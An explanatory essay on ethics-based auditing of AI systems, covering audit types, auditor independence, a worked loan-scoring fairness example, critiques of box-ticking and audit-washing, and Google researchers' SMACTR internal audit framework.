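# Ethics-based auditing of AI systems: the case for and against

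## What an ethics-based audit is

An ethics-based audit is a structured check on whether an organisation, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system it builds or uses, behaves consistently with a stated set of ethical principles. The principles may be the organisation's own or come from an outside body such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. An auditor compares documents, interviews, code or test results with the principles and then gives an opinion. The method took shape around 2020, after companies and governments had spent several years writing many principles for AI but had found few ways to apply them.

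Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found 84, 88% of them dating from after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Five themes each appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No theme appeared in all of them, and the counts overstate the agreement because each theme grouped together different concerns. Justice and fairness, for example, included passages about bias, diversity, access to technology and the right to challenge a decision. Researchers at the University of Oxford, where much of the work on ethics-based auditing began, usually start from five slightly different principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, which covers both whether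 people can understand a system and whether someone is accountable for it.

Developers got little practical help from either list. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) cited a survey in which 79% of tech workers said they would like practical resources for dealing with ethical questions. They also cited interviews at five companies that develop AI systems, where developers knew that ethics might matter to their work but their employers seemed to give them no tools or methods for it. Morley and colleagues then reviewed 425 sources and sorted the tools into a grid of the five Oxford principles against seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after launch. The tools were unevenly spread across the grid. Developers who wanted to explain a model's outputs during testing had many to choose from, while almost all the tools for beneficence were for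 the first planning stages.

People in the field call this the gap between principles and practice. Closing it requires operationalising principles, which means turning them into specific claims, measures, tasks and decisions. Auditing appealed to researchers because an auditor could check whether anyone had done this.

### From audit to ethics-based audit

In the broadest sense, an audit is an independent examination of something in order to express an opinion on it. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, took that definition from the general auditing literature. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on how AI developers could support their claims about their systems, defines auditing more narrowly as a structured process for comparing what an organisation has done or is doing with relevant principles, regulations or norms.

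The auditor needs to know in advance which principles, regulations or norms to measure a system against. These are the audit's baseline, and Mökander sorts AI audits by the type of baseline they use. Some use technical specifications, such as a minimum accuracy, and others use the law. An ethics-based audit uses ethical principles that the organisation has adopted voluntarily, so it deals with what the organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. Because the auditor's opinion is limited to this baseline, an auditor can report that a lender kept to its own definition of fairness without judging whether that definition is good.

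Some writers speak of "ethical audits" instead. In his doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Mökander avoids that phrase because it could just as well describe an audit that the auditor conducts in an ethical manner. "Ethics-based" refers only to the baseline. (The drug company AstraZeneca, whose own audit Mökander studied, funded the doctorate.)

### What the auditor examines

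Suppose a bank uses software to score applicants for personal loans. An auditor could examine a person, such as the manager who overrides the scores; an organisational unit, such as the team that built the software; a process, such as the bank's procedure for approving new models; or the scoring system itself. One audit can cover several of these.

Audits of the same system can also examine different things. A functionality audit examines the rationale for decisions, in this case why the bank scores people on these factors and not others. A code audit examines the source code. An impact audit examines the system's effects, such as which applicants the bank refuses, how often, and how the refusals affect them.

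Audits can also be divided into process audits and technical audits, a distinction that is easy to miss when a company says only that it has had an audit. In a process audit, the auditor examines procedures and records but does not test the AI system. In a technical audit, the auditor examines or tests the system's code, data or outputs. At the bank, a process auditor would read the policy on testing for bias, interview staff and check that someone had run the tests, while a technical auditor would run the tests.

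Process audits and technical audits can each miss problems that the other would catch. The bank might follow an excellent procedure and still end up with a biased model. A technical auditor might find the bias without learning that it came from a careless choice of training data two years earlier. Mökander therefore recommends combining the two. They also require different access. An outsider can sometimes test a system without its owner's consent by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs, but a process auditor needs the organisation to open its files.

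### Who does the auditing

Auditors also classify audits by who carries them out. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on audit policy, gives the usual definitions. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner, or someone the partner hires, audits the company, typically to check whether it is keeping to the contract. A city that buys facial recognition software might do this. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is engaged specifically to audit and usually works to existing standards.

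Papers define these labels differently. If the bank pays a consultancy to audit its loan software, the usual definition makes it a third-party audit, although *Outsider Oversight* records a dispute over whether an audit counts as external when the company pays for it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, would call the consultancy a second party because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call it an "external" auditor, and reserves "third party" for those the company has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups.

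A reader who learns that a company has passed a third-party audit does not know who paid for it. Auditor independence, meaning freedom from the audited party's influence, depends on who pays the auditor, who selects the auditor, who sets the scope, and what the auditor may see and publish. Even a first-party audit needs some independence, so the internal auditors should be outside the project's chain of command.

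### How it differs from neighbouring practices

A code of ethics states an organisation's commitments, and a code of conduct adds concrete standards of behaviour. Neither involves any checking, but both give an auditor a starting point. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* points out that by publishing a code, a developer concedes that the code's criteria are a fair way to judge its behaviour.

Certification ends with an official document from a third party stating that an organisation or product has reached a certain standard. An audit can supply the grounds for a certificate, but it can equally end in an internal memo. An impact assessment is an estimate of the risks a system poses, given its design and intended purpose, and organisations usually make one before they use the system. The Canadian government's rules on automated decisions centre on such assessments. An auditor might well check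 whether the bank carried out the impact assessment it had promised, and whether anybody acted on it.

An ethics-based audit is clearly distinct from a legal compliance check in theory, but the two overlap a good deal in practice. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a conformity assessment that measures high-risk systems against the Act's own requirements. But the same comparison of approval rates could serve as evidence under both discrimination law and the bank's own principle of fairness. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that an auditor can cover ethical, legal and technical questions in a single audit.

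### An audit trail for a loan-scoring system

Process auditors rely on what an organisation has written down. An audit trail is a traceable record of who decided what, when, why and on what evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites the flight data recorder of a commercial aircraft as a precedent, but the trail it proposes for AI could begin much earlier, when a team first defines the problem. The report also defines a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough for evidence to count for or against it.

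The invented bank has published the principle "We treat applicants fairly." No test result could contradict that sentence as written. Morley and colleagues had the same problem with the principle of justice, so they broke it down into requirements, including avoiding unfair bias, offering redress and dealing openly with trade-offs. The bank begins with bias. Younger customers have complained about refusals, so the lending team writes down the claim that the system approves applicants under 30 at almost the same rate as applicants aged 30 and over.

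The team must define "almost" as a number, so it picks statistical parity, which compares approval rates between groups, and allows a gap of at most five percentage points in either direction.

This choice is debatable. Suppose 80% of older applicants would repay a loan but only 70% of younger ones would. A perfect forecaster would approve everyone who would repay and no one else, yet it would fail the bank's test because the two groups' approval rates would differ by ten percentage points. The same forecaster would pass if the team compared approval rates only among people who would repay. The trail should therefore record which other measures the team considered and why it rejected them.

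The team then gathers evidence by running the system on 10,000 past applications. It approves 3,600 of the 6,000 older applicants (60%) and 2,080 of the 4,000 younger ones (52%). The gap is eight points, so the claim is false. An analyst traces most of the gap to the weight the model gives to length of credit history, which people in their twenties have had little time to build up. With a lower weight, the approval rates are 59% and 56%, a gap of three points, but the expected share of approved borrowers who default rises from 3.0% to 3.3%.

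The head of consumer lending, Maria Lindqvist, now has to decide whether fairness, on this definition, is worth the extra defaults. On 14 March she rejects the original version, approves the revised one and orders a repeat of the test on live applications in June. In her signed entry, she gives her reasons and mentions that the risk department objected.

An auditor who comes in the autumn can trace the decision from Lindqvist's signature back to the published principle. A process auditor would check that the test came before the decision, that Lindqvist had the authority to decide, and that the June test took place. A technical auditor would rerun the figures.

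AI developers do not routinely keep records of this kind. Verma and colleagues report that documentation requirements remain vague compared with those in fields such as healthcare, and that developers busy with several projects tend to treat documentation as optional.

### Where the idea came from

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how to check that software meets fixed standards of function and reliability. The idea of auditing algorithms for their social effects comes from the social sciences. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) modelled it on the "audit study", a type of field experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version for the job market, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names that suggest different races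 and count the replies.

Sandvig and colleagues wanted researchers to test internet platforms in a similar way. Their first example was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines owned and had tuned to show its own flights first. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. US regulators responded in 1984 with a rule that let anyone ask for the ranking criteria. The researchers also wanted to study practices that broke no law. They pointed to YouTube users who had learned to attach revealing thumbnails to videos on topical subjects, so that the site's recommendations might lead viewers from political videos to ones featuring cleavage. They admitted that nobody had measured the effect, but still thought it a proper subject for research in the public interest.

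An audit of this sort is adversarial. The company takes no part, so the audit leaves no record of how the company made its decisions. The collaborative kind grew out of financial and safety auditing. In 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* called for work on third-party audits and audit trails, and researchers at Google published a framework for auditing a company's systems from within. From 2021 Mökander, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and other Oxford colleagues developed the approach in a series of papers, calling it ethics-based auditing. Their definition covers both kinds of audit, though in Mökander's account collaborative auditors aim to provide assurance and adversarial auditors aim to expose harm. He also conceded in 2023 that empirical research had not yet confirmed either the benefits that supporters claimed for AI auditing or the limitations that critics saw in it.

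## The argument for an ethical audit trail and the argument that it becomes box-ticking

Supporters and critics of ethics-based auditing have little evidence to draw on, so they have mostly argued from how organisations tend to behave. Supporters expect a company that has to record its ethical decisions to make them more carefully, while critics expect it to learn how to produce good records instead. The people who proposed the method also wrote one of the more detailed lists of its limits, so the two sides disagree more about how often problems will occur than about which problems are possible.

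### The case for auditing

Mökander, Morley, Floridi and an Oxford colleague set out the case in 2021. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A system that makes decisions applies value judgements that people made while designing it. Outsiders, and often the company's own managers, cannot see those judgements.
2. A company that follows regular procedures and documents them lets other people see how it reached a decision.
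3. People who examine a system early, and keep examining it, can correct some faults before anyone gets hurt.
4. When a record names the person who took a decision and gives the reasons, others can hold that person responsible.

A company that submits to ethics-based audits is more likely to keep to its principles, and outsiders can more easily tell whether it does.

The Oxford group said that an audit helps only when combined with justifiable values and sincere intentions. That is a large condition, because the companies that worry critics are the insincere ones.

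The group listed six advantages. The most basic is that an audit helps executives and legislators decide what to do, because nobody can judge whether a system is ethical without knowing what it does. At the invented bank, Maria Lindqvist could weigh fairness against defaults only because her team had measured both. Audits can also increase public trust, since people who receive an explanation can contest a decision. The group sees an economic benefit in this, because people who fear a useful technology may not use it. A company chooses its own principles, so it can fit the audit to local norms and laws. Early testing can prevent suffering, because developers who learn of a likely harm can still reweight the training data, constrain the model or adjust its outputs. An audit can ease the conflict of interest between outsiders who want to look inside a system and an owner who has trade secrets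 and customers' privacy to protect, if the owner shows the sensitive files only to an authorised auditor. Audits also help people assign accountability, by linking developers to executives inside the company and by giving courts evidence when a victim seeks redress.

Somebody has to look at the system to diagnose or prevent a problem, but a company can gain trust if people only believe that somebody has looked.

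The Oxford group called the advantages potential, and "far from being guaranteed". To get them, they argued, an audit should meet seven criteria:

- Holistic: auditors treat the system as part of a larger organisation and society. After a failure, people tend to look for the broken part, but most serious errors come from flawed requirements and not from coding mistakes.
- Traceable: the organisation assigns responsibilities and documents decisions so that others can follow them up.
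- Accountable: unethical behaviour leads to proportionate sanctions.
- Strategic: the organisation's policies and rewards point the same way as its values. A lending team whose bonuses depend only on profit will struggle with this one.
- Dialectic: auditors and system owners work together, with the auditor making sure that someone asks and answers the right questions.
- Continuous: auditors keep monitoring the system's effects after launch.
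- Driving re-design: developers use the findings in the next version.

An audit trail by itself meets only one of the seven criteria, traceability. The other six depend on what the organisation does with the trail, and the group admitted that no audit is likely to meet all seven at once. Two of the criteria also conflict. An auditor who has helped a bank decide how to test its software may find it awkward to report that the tests were poor, let alone to recommend sanctions. The group recognised that auditors might be lenient with their clients and suggested that both the auditor and the system owner should lose their licences if a system fails. That remedy needs a licensing authority, and the group acknowledged that auditing still lacked a clear institutional structure.

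### The limits that supporters concede

Some limits are technical. Tests in a controlled setting support only limited conclusions about how a system will behave with real customers, and an auditor cannot vouch for versions that don't exist yet. Complex models make it hard to trace a harm back to the choice that caused it. An audit can also create a risk by exposing customers' data to the auditor, and in 2021 most schemes did nothing to prevent that.

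Money and power also limit auditing. Relative to income, audits cost small companies more than large ones. Companies know their systems better than any public authority and can use that knowledge to argue for weaker standards. They can also cheat. The group's example was Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust emissions during official tests.

Auditors also need access, which requires either the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. Even a cooperative company may lack the necessary data. If the bank does not know its applicants' ethnicity, an auditor cannot find out whether it refuses some ethnic groups more often than others. A company that dislikes one country's rules may move to another. The group concluded that an ethics-based audit can be no better than the institution behind it.

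They thought future research might ease the technical limits. They were less hopeful about the conceptual ones, because no technical advance will settle what fairness means. Critics start with that problem.

### Opposite decisions that both count as fair

If a company's principles are vague enough, almost any decision will fit them. There is also no settled list of principles. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews of the field, each of which reduced it to between three and ten main principles. One of these reviews found 54 ethical terms in 93 articles on ethics-based auditing alone.

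Agreement on a principle would not end the difficulty. Suppose the bank receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B only 30 would. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the bank can predict perfectly who will repay. It could then adopt any of these policies:

| Policy | Loans to A | Loans to B | Good borrowers refused in A | Good borrowers refused in B | Defaults |
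|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who would repay | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lend to the 45 likeliest to repay in each group | 45 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Make 90 loans, with B's approval rate at 80% of A's | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lend to the 60 likeliest to repay in each group | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The first policy treats good borrowers alike but approves applicants from group A twice as often as applicants from group B. The second policy makes the approval rates equal, but to do this the bank turns away 15 people who would have repaid, all of them in group A. It also lends to 15 people in group B who will default, and they may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. The third policy is a compromise based on a common rule of thumb that the lower approval rate should be at least 80% of the higher one.

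The fourth policy passes both tests. Approval rates are equal and no good borrower is refused a loan, so the two definitions do not strictly exclude each other. But 30 of the 120 loans default, and a bank that had to absorb those losses would probably raise its interest rates or stop lending.

If repayment rates differ between the groups and the model is any use at all, the bank cannot equalise both approval rates and error rates. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the bank approves, and *f* the share of the remaining applicants whom it approves by mistake. The group's approval rate is then *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates is (*t* − *f*) multiplied by the difference in *p*, which here is 0.3. A perfect predictor has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the gap is 30 percentage points.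 A more realistic model with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 would leave a gap of 21 points. The gap disappears only when *t* equals *f*, meaning the bank is as likely to approve someone who will default as someone who will repay.

A manager could cite "We treat applicants fairly" to justify any of the four policies, and an auditor who checked only that the decision referred to the principle would pass them all. Supporters accept this. The Oxford group thinks a company's choice of definition of fairness matters less than whether it publicly states and justifies that choice.

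Recording the choice mainly makes it harder for the bank to change definitions unnoticed, though it cannot show that the choice was right. Without a record, the bank could judge its personal loans by approval rates and its credit cards by the treatment of good borrowers, picking whichever test each product passes. The Oxford group calls this "ethics shopping". A dated entry also requires the bank to state who loses out. If Lindqvist chose the second policy, she would have to write down that 15 creditworthy people in group A would not get a loan, and a successor who dropped the policy would have to explain why 15 fewer people in group B should get one.

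This works only if the bank commits to a definition of fairness before it sees the results and someone outside the bank can read the entry. In practice the evidence is also incomplete, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. So the indeterminacy objection seems right about any audit that ends with the verdict "fair". It has less force against an auditor who reports which definition the bank adopted, what the bank gave up by adopting it, and whether the bank kept to it.

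### The measures available to an auditor

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the company's word will look for a way to measure its system, and computer scientists have proposed many. For *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) searched two large databases of computing research for peer-reviewed papers, mostly from 2017 to August 2023, that proposed ways to measure whether an AI system follows an ethical principle. They used eleven principles from Jobin and colleagues' survey of guidelines. They also followed up citations and asked three experts for suggestions. After reading 593 papers in full, they kept 257, which contained 791 measures, and recorded which part of the system each measure examines and what kind of harm it might help detect.

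Four principles accounted for about 90% of the measures: fairness (367), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84). The other seven (freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility) had 79 between them. Non-maleficence and responsibility each appeared in more of the guidelines than privacy did, so the priorities of guideline writers don't fully explain the shortage.

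An auditor therefore has too many measures to choose from for some principles and hardly any for others. With 367 measures of fairness, a company has a good chance of finding one that suits it. Most of the measures also lack a pass mark. The source papers state an explicit criterion for only 213 of the 791, and few of those papers discuss what threshold would be appropriate. Someone usually has to choose the threshold, as with the bank's limit of five percentage points.

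Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its training data, to a harm that users later experienced. More than half of the measures examine the model and over 40% examine its outputs, with some overlap, while only a quarter examine how people interact with those outputs. Only a few papers, all on energy use and emissions, explained how to use a measure for long-term monitoring. These gaps undercut the premise that early scrutiny prevents harm. A low score may still be a useful warning, but the researchers who designed these measures had not shown that it predicts harm to anyone.

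The review misses measures that companies use internally or that appeared only in preprints, and it covers systems built for specific applications better than general-purpose models. The lead author coded most of the entries, after double-coding the first 100 with a colleague. Google funded the project, and two of the five authors work there. Still, the imbalance between principles is so large that different coding probably wouldn't remove it.

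The shortage of measures may matter less than it seems for a principle like responsibility. It is hard to imagine a useful score for whether somebody took responsibility for a loan model. The signed entries in an audit trail are better evidence, if they are honest.

### Organisations that make themselves auditable

Box-ticking means completing required records without any effect on the decisions they describe, and complaints about it are much older than AI. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), first published in 1997. He studied the spread of auditing and performance measurement through public services in Britain and elsewhere, and traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. He argued that people expected more from audits than auditors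 could deliver, and that audits brought in values of their own, often harming the organisations being audited.

An auditor cannot easily observe whether a university teaches well or a bank lends fairly but can inspect committees, forms, targets and signatures, so organisations set these up to give the auditor something to inspect. Power (2019) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that this process, by which organisations are "made auditable", keeps the audit society growing. Staff learn to focus on what the auditor will look at. Critics have documented the results in many places: people pursue the target instead of its purpose, bureaucracy grows in the name of efficiency, and trust in professional judgement declines.

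Organisation theorists call it decoupling when an organisation's formal, auditable procedures diverge from what it does. At the bank this could happen in two ways. The lending team might approve a model, write up its reasons the following week and backdate the fairness test. Or the team might follow the procedure honestly, comparing approval rates every quarter, while younger customers who expect a refusal stop applying. The gap in approval rates would stay below five points even though fewer young people would get loans. A careful auditor might catch the backdating, but in the second case the file would contain no error to find. Safety engineers have likewise seen unsafe aircraft with complete files.

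AI shows some sign of the same tendency. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed a catalogue kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which listed 938 tools for trustworthy AI in July 2025. These included 24 trust marks, which are labels or certificates for systems or organisations that meet set criteria. The marks most often dealt with testing a finished system or monitoring it in use, and much less often with planning, design and data collection, where many ethical problems begin and where fixing them costs least. Training and other educational resources were the rarest type of tool in the catalogue.

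Papademas and colleagues argue that late checks encourage a "check-box oriented mentality", and that organisations that rely on tools and procedures may come to think that using the tool correctly fulfils their moral responsibility. Figures support the first claim, but the second rests on argument alone. The researchers counted entries using the catalogue's own labels and did not study what happened at any company that had earned a trust mark. A trust mark also differs from an audit trail, which can begin when a team first defines its problem. If anything, the figures support the Oxford group's insistence that auditors should be involved throughout.

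In the 2019 paper, Power restated his old thesis but added that audit trails can also strengthen values, by giving them a visibility and practical reality inside an organisation that they would otherwise lack. He borrowed an example from Anthony Hopwood, another accounting scholar. Health economists had promoted the idea of the cost of caring for a patient, but hospitals could act on it only when accountants began to calculate it. The same could be true of the difference in approval rates between younger and older borrowers, because managers cannot ask why it has risen until the bank's analysts calculate it every quarter.

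Power now describes a trade-off between the risks and benefits of accounting for values. Both arise because people who repeatedly produce a figure begin to treat it as the truth about their performance, even when they know how much it leaves out. This habit could give fairness some weight at the bank, but it could also make everyone forget that Lindqvist's team chose statistical parity from several definitions of fairness.

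In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power also acknowledged three weaknesses that critics had found in his original argument. It concentrated on the United Kingdom, offered no mechanism to explain why the effects persist, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the outcome that the theory is meant to explain. Someone who studies only organisations where auditing went wrong cannot say how often it goes wrong. Power offers the 2019 model as an answer to the criticisms, but it is a theory of how the process works and contains no estimate of how common decoupling is. His work gives good reason to look for decoupling in AI audits, but does not justify assuming that every audit trail is for show.

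### Credit that a company has not earned

Suppose the bank's paperwork is in order, its auditor gives a favourable opinion, and the bank announces that its lending software has "passed an independent ethics audit". Customers will probably take this to mean that the software is fair, although the auditor may have carried out only a process audit.

Audit-washing is the use of an audit to suggest more assurance than its scope or quality supports. Goodman and Tréhu use the term in the title of the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. A related term is ethicswashing, which Papademas and colleagues defined in their 2025 paper as a misleading and superficial show of commitment to ethical standards without substantive action. An audit can make that show more convincing because the praise appears to come from someone else.

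On this view, a poor audit is worse than none. A customer who would have complained may decide that experts have already looked into the problem, and a regulator with a small staff may focus on companies that have not been audited. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that current efforts to develop audit standards can be harmful as well as insufficient. They say internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They prefer external audits, but only with credible standards, and they think industry-led standards and audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

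The Oxford group has the same worry but draws the opposite conclusion, that audits ought to make "bluewashing" harder because they give outsiders a way to check companies' claims. Bluewashing is the group's term for making unsupported ethical claims, which companies were doing long before anyone audited them. The group is comparing an audited company with one that has merely published its principles, whereas critics usually compare a weak audit with a strong one or with a public investigation. Both comparisons are fair, since a weak audit might improve on published principles and still delay a stronger audit or a public investigation.

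Much depends on what the company has to publish. If the bank had to release the auditor's baseline, scope, access and findings along with the favourable opinion, a journalist could quickly see that nobody had tested the software. If it may publish the opinion alone, audit-washing carries almost no risk. The auditor's incentives also matter, and the best evidence on what happens when companies pay their auditors comes from finance. Manheim and colleagues put their hopes in standards boards, but a board can decide only what a proper audit should contain, and someone else has to make companies commission one and disclose the result.

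### Private audits and public decisions

The remaining objection applies even to an honest and competent audit. In the loan example, the choice between the first two policies decides whether 15 creditworthy people in group A get loans or 15 people in group B do. Societies normally settle questions like this through legislatures and courts, where the people affected have some say. If the bank chooses the definition and a consultancy confirms that the bank kept to it, two private companies have settled the question.

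Papademas and colleagues found a similar pattern in the OECD's catalogue, where the trust marks were mainly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and much less often for policymakers or the public sector. The researchers argue that the people closest to production therefore decide what counts as trustworthy, and may not see harms that are obvious to the people affected. Companies can also exploit ethics to delay or avoid good and necessary laws, which the Oxford group calls "ethics lobbying".

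The group replies that ethics-based auditing begins where the law ends. They also say that people must resist any shift of power and ultimate responsibility from the courts to private actors. They propose that regulators keep the power to impose sanctions and to authorise independent agencies that carry out the audits. They suggest modelling this on the US Food and Drug Administration, which tests and approves medicines before companies can sell them.

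This answers the objection, but an audit by a government-authorised agency, backed by sanctions, is no longer the voluntary arrangement the group described, in which a company picks its own principles. The public regains control if the agency picks them, though the company can then no longer fit the audit to its own values. If the company still picks them, the agency may end up enforcing a definition of fairness that no citizen voted for. A legislature could settle some of the definitions and leave the rest to companies. It would have to decide which ones to settle, and an audit trail could at least show it what choices companies have been making in the meantime.

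### What the cases can test

Supporters and critics both expect audited companies to produce a complete file, so having one is weak evidence for either side. The dates in it are more informative. If supporters are right, people will have written the entries before or during the decisions they describe, and some of those decisions will have changed as a result, with teams delaying launches, altering models or dropping projects. Critics expect people to write the entries afterwards, to explain decisions they would have made anyway. Changed decisions are especially important evidence because there are no victims to count when an audit prevents a harm.

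Supporters also expect that when something goes wrong, investigators will be able to follow the trail to a person who had the authority to decide, and that some consequence will result. Critics argue that the trail will show that everyone followed the procedure, and that the company will use it as a defence.

A company's response to unfavourable results is another test of whether it is box-ticking. A company that takes its baseline seriously will keep to it and let outsiders see the results. One that is box-ticking will switch to another measure, narrow the audit's scope or find a reason not to publish. When it does publish, it will claim more than the auditor's work supports.

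Whether private auditing displaces law is harder to test, since no one can observe the laws that a country would otherwise have passed. If the critics are right, governments will probably accept companies' own audits in place of rules, whereas if the Oxford group is right, legislators will borrow methods from voluntary audits and attach penalties to them.

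## An internal audit before launch: the framework by Google researchers

An audit trail can change a decision only if someone starts it before the decision is final. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out how a company could audit its own AI products while developing them. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The other, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google.

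Raji and colleagues named the framework SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees carries out this first-party audit, which combines a process audit with tests of the system. The researchers warn that the work is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

Auditors assess the system against the company's own list of AI principles. Raji and colleagues knew that critics found such lists vague, but chose them because the industry had no agreed standard. They reduce some of the vagueness by starting from possible failures. For example, a team can list the ways a photo booth might breach a customer's privacy and check each one, which is easier than testing the booth for "privacy" in general.

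The Google researchers explain the stages of the audit with two projects at an invented consultancy, Company X. The company's principles are transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence; responsibility and accountability; and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Another client wants software to screen for child abuse, similar to real tools that researchers and journalists had already studied.

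### The five stages

| Stage | From the product and engineering teams | From the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; statement of the company's AI principles | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interviews; system overview; records of earlier versions | Map of the people involved; interview findings; start of the failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Model cards and datasheets | Checklist of required documents |
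| Testing | Access to the system | Test results; ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Plan for fixing problems, written jointly with the auditors | Final failure analysis; design history file; summary report |

During scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for, whom it might affect and what has happened with similar products, and they do very little with the software itself. Raji and colleagues want a review board that includes independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. In the photo booth example, the worst outcome seems at this stage to be a dissatisfied customer.

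During mapping, the auditors record who worked on the booth and in what role, so that a later investigator knows whom to ask. They then interview these people about how it could fail. They find that the booth will fail some people more than others, such as autistic customers and people from cultures with different habits of smiling. Raji and colleagues recommend long, open interviews because engineers can make several choices that are each sensible but cause trouble in combination.

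In the artifact collection stage, the auditors check that the product team has the required documents. A model card describes how a team built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet gives similar information about a dataset, including how its creators collected it. The booth's developers trained their model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. Raji and colleagues also report that 85.8% of the faces are darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned, but they appear to have swapped the two figures. In a real datasheet, that mistake would lead auditors to look for the wrong bias.

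The auditors then choose inputs to try to make the system fail. They chart the results, rating each risk as high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity, and note which principle it threatens. The booth works less well for groups that are rare in the training data, which threatens the justice principle. It also captures images of faces, which raises a privacy problem.

At the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. For the booth, the plan could be to train a new version on more varied faces, switch the smile trigger off by default and tell customers how the company stores their pictures. Company X could then approve the product.

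### What the framework borrows

Aircraft designers use checklists to remind themselves of questions and unusual cases they might otherwise miss. Raji and colleagues adopted the idea but warned that people can apply a checklist blindly, and that yes/no questions such as "Have you assessed the ethical risks?" invite box-ticking. They suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed the risks, because that is harder to answer without having done the assessment.

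The design history file comes from the medical device industry. US law requires manufacturers to follow documented design procedures and keep a file of the requirements, reviews, tests and changes at every stage, with a risk assessment that they update as they discover new risks. SMACTR's version, the closest thing in the framework to an audit trail, would hold all the documents from the audit and let a reader reconstruct the main decisions.

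Device makers usually set their requirements in advance and check the product against them, but AI developers work in quick iterations, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge makes auditing harder. Documents may be missing or scattered across teams, and the requirements may never have been written down. In such cases, Raji and colleagues allow auditors to have the product team write the missing documents afterwards, or to write the documents themselves.

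That is practical, but critics of auditing expect to find entries written after the decision, so the file should at least identify them.

The framework borrows from finance the idea that internal auditors should have access to any person or record they need. Much of its method for finding and ranking risks comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a technique it takes from aerospace.

### One line of a failure analysis

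Failure modes and effects analysis is a methodical search for the ways a design could fail. Engineers divide a product into functions, or a process into steps, and ask how each could go wrong. They write down the effect and cause of every failure. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, in which engineers then score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) scored each item from 1 to 10 using scales from the car industry. A high detection score means that the team would probably miss the failure.

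A line for the photo booth might look like this. The failure comes from Raji and colleagues' example, but the scores are invented.

| Item | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Take a picture when the customer smiles | |
| Failure mode | The software does not recognise an unusual smile | |
| Effect | The customer pays and gets no picture | Severity: 5 |
| Cause | The training data contain few smiles of that kind | Occurrence: 3 |
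| Current control | A test of average accuracy, which would probably hide the problem | Detection: 8 |
| Risk priority number | 5 × 3 × 8 | 120 |
| Action | Add a button; test each group of customers separately | |

With a button, the customer loses very little when the software fails, so the severity might fall to 2. Separate tests might lower the detection score to 3. The new number would be 2 × 3 × 3, or 18.

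An occurrence score of 3 is reasonable if few of the booth's customers have unusual smiles, but the booth will fail those few on almost every visit. If the team counted only them, it might enter a 9, and the smile problem's number would be 360 instead of 120. Suppose another line, about the camera firing before people have settled in their seats, scores 144. The engineers would then fix the smile problem first only if the team had used the higher occurrence score. A company with a fairness principle has a good reason to use that score, but the scoring method doesn't require it.

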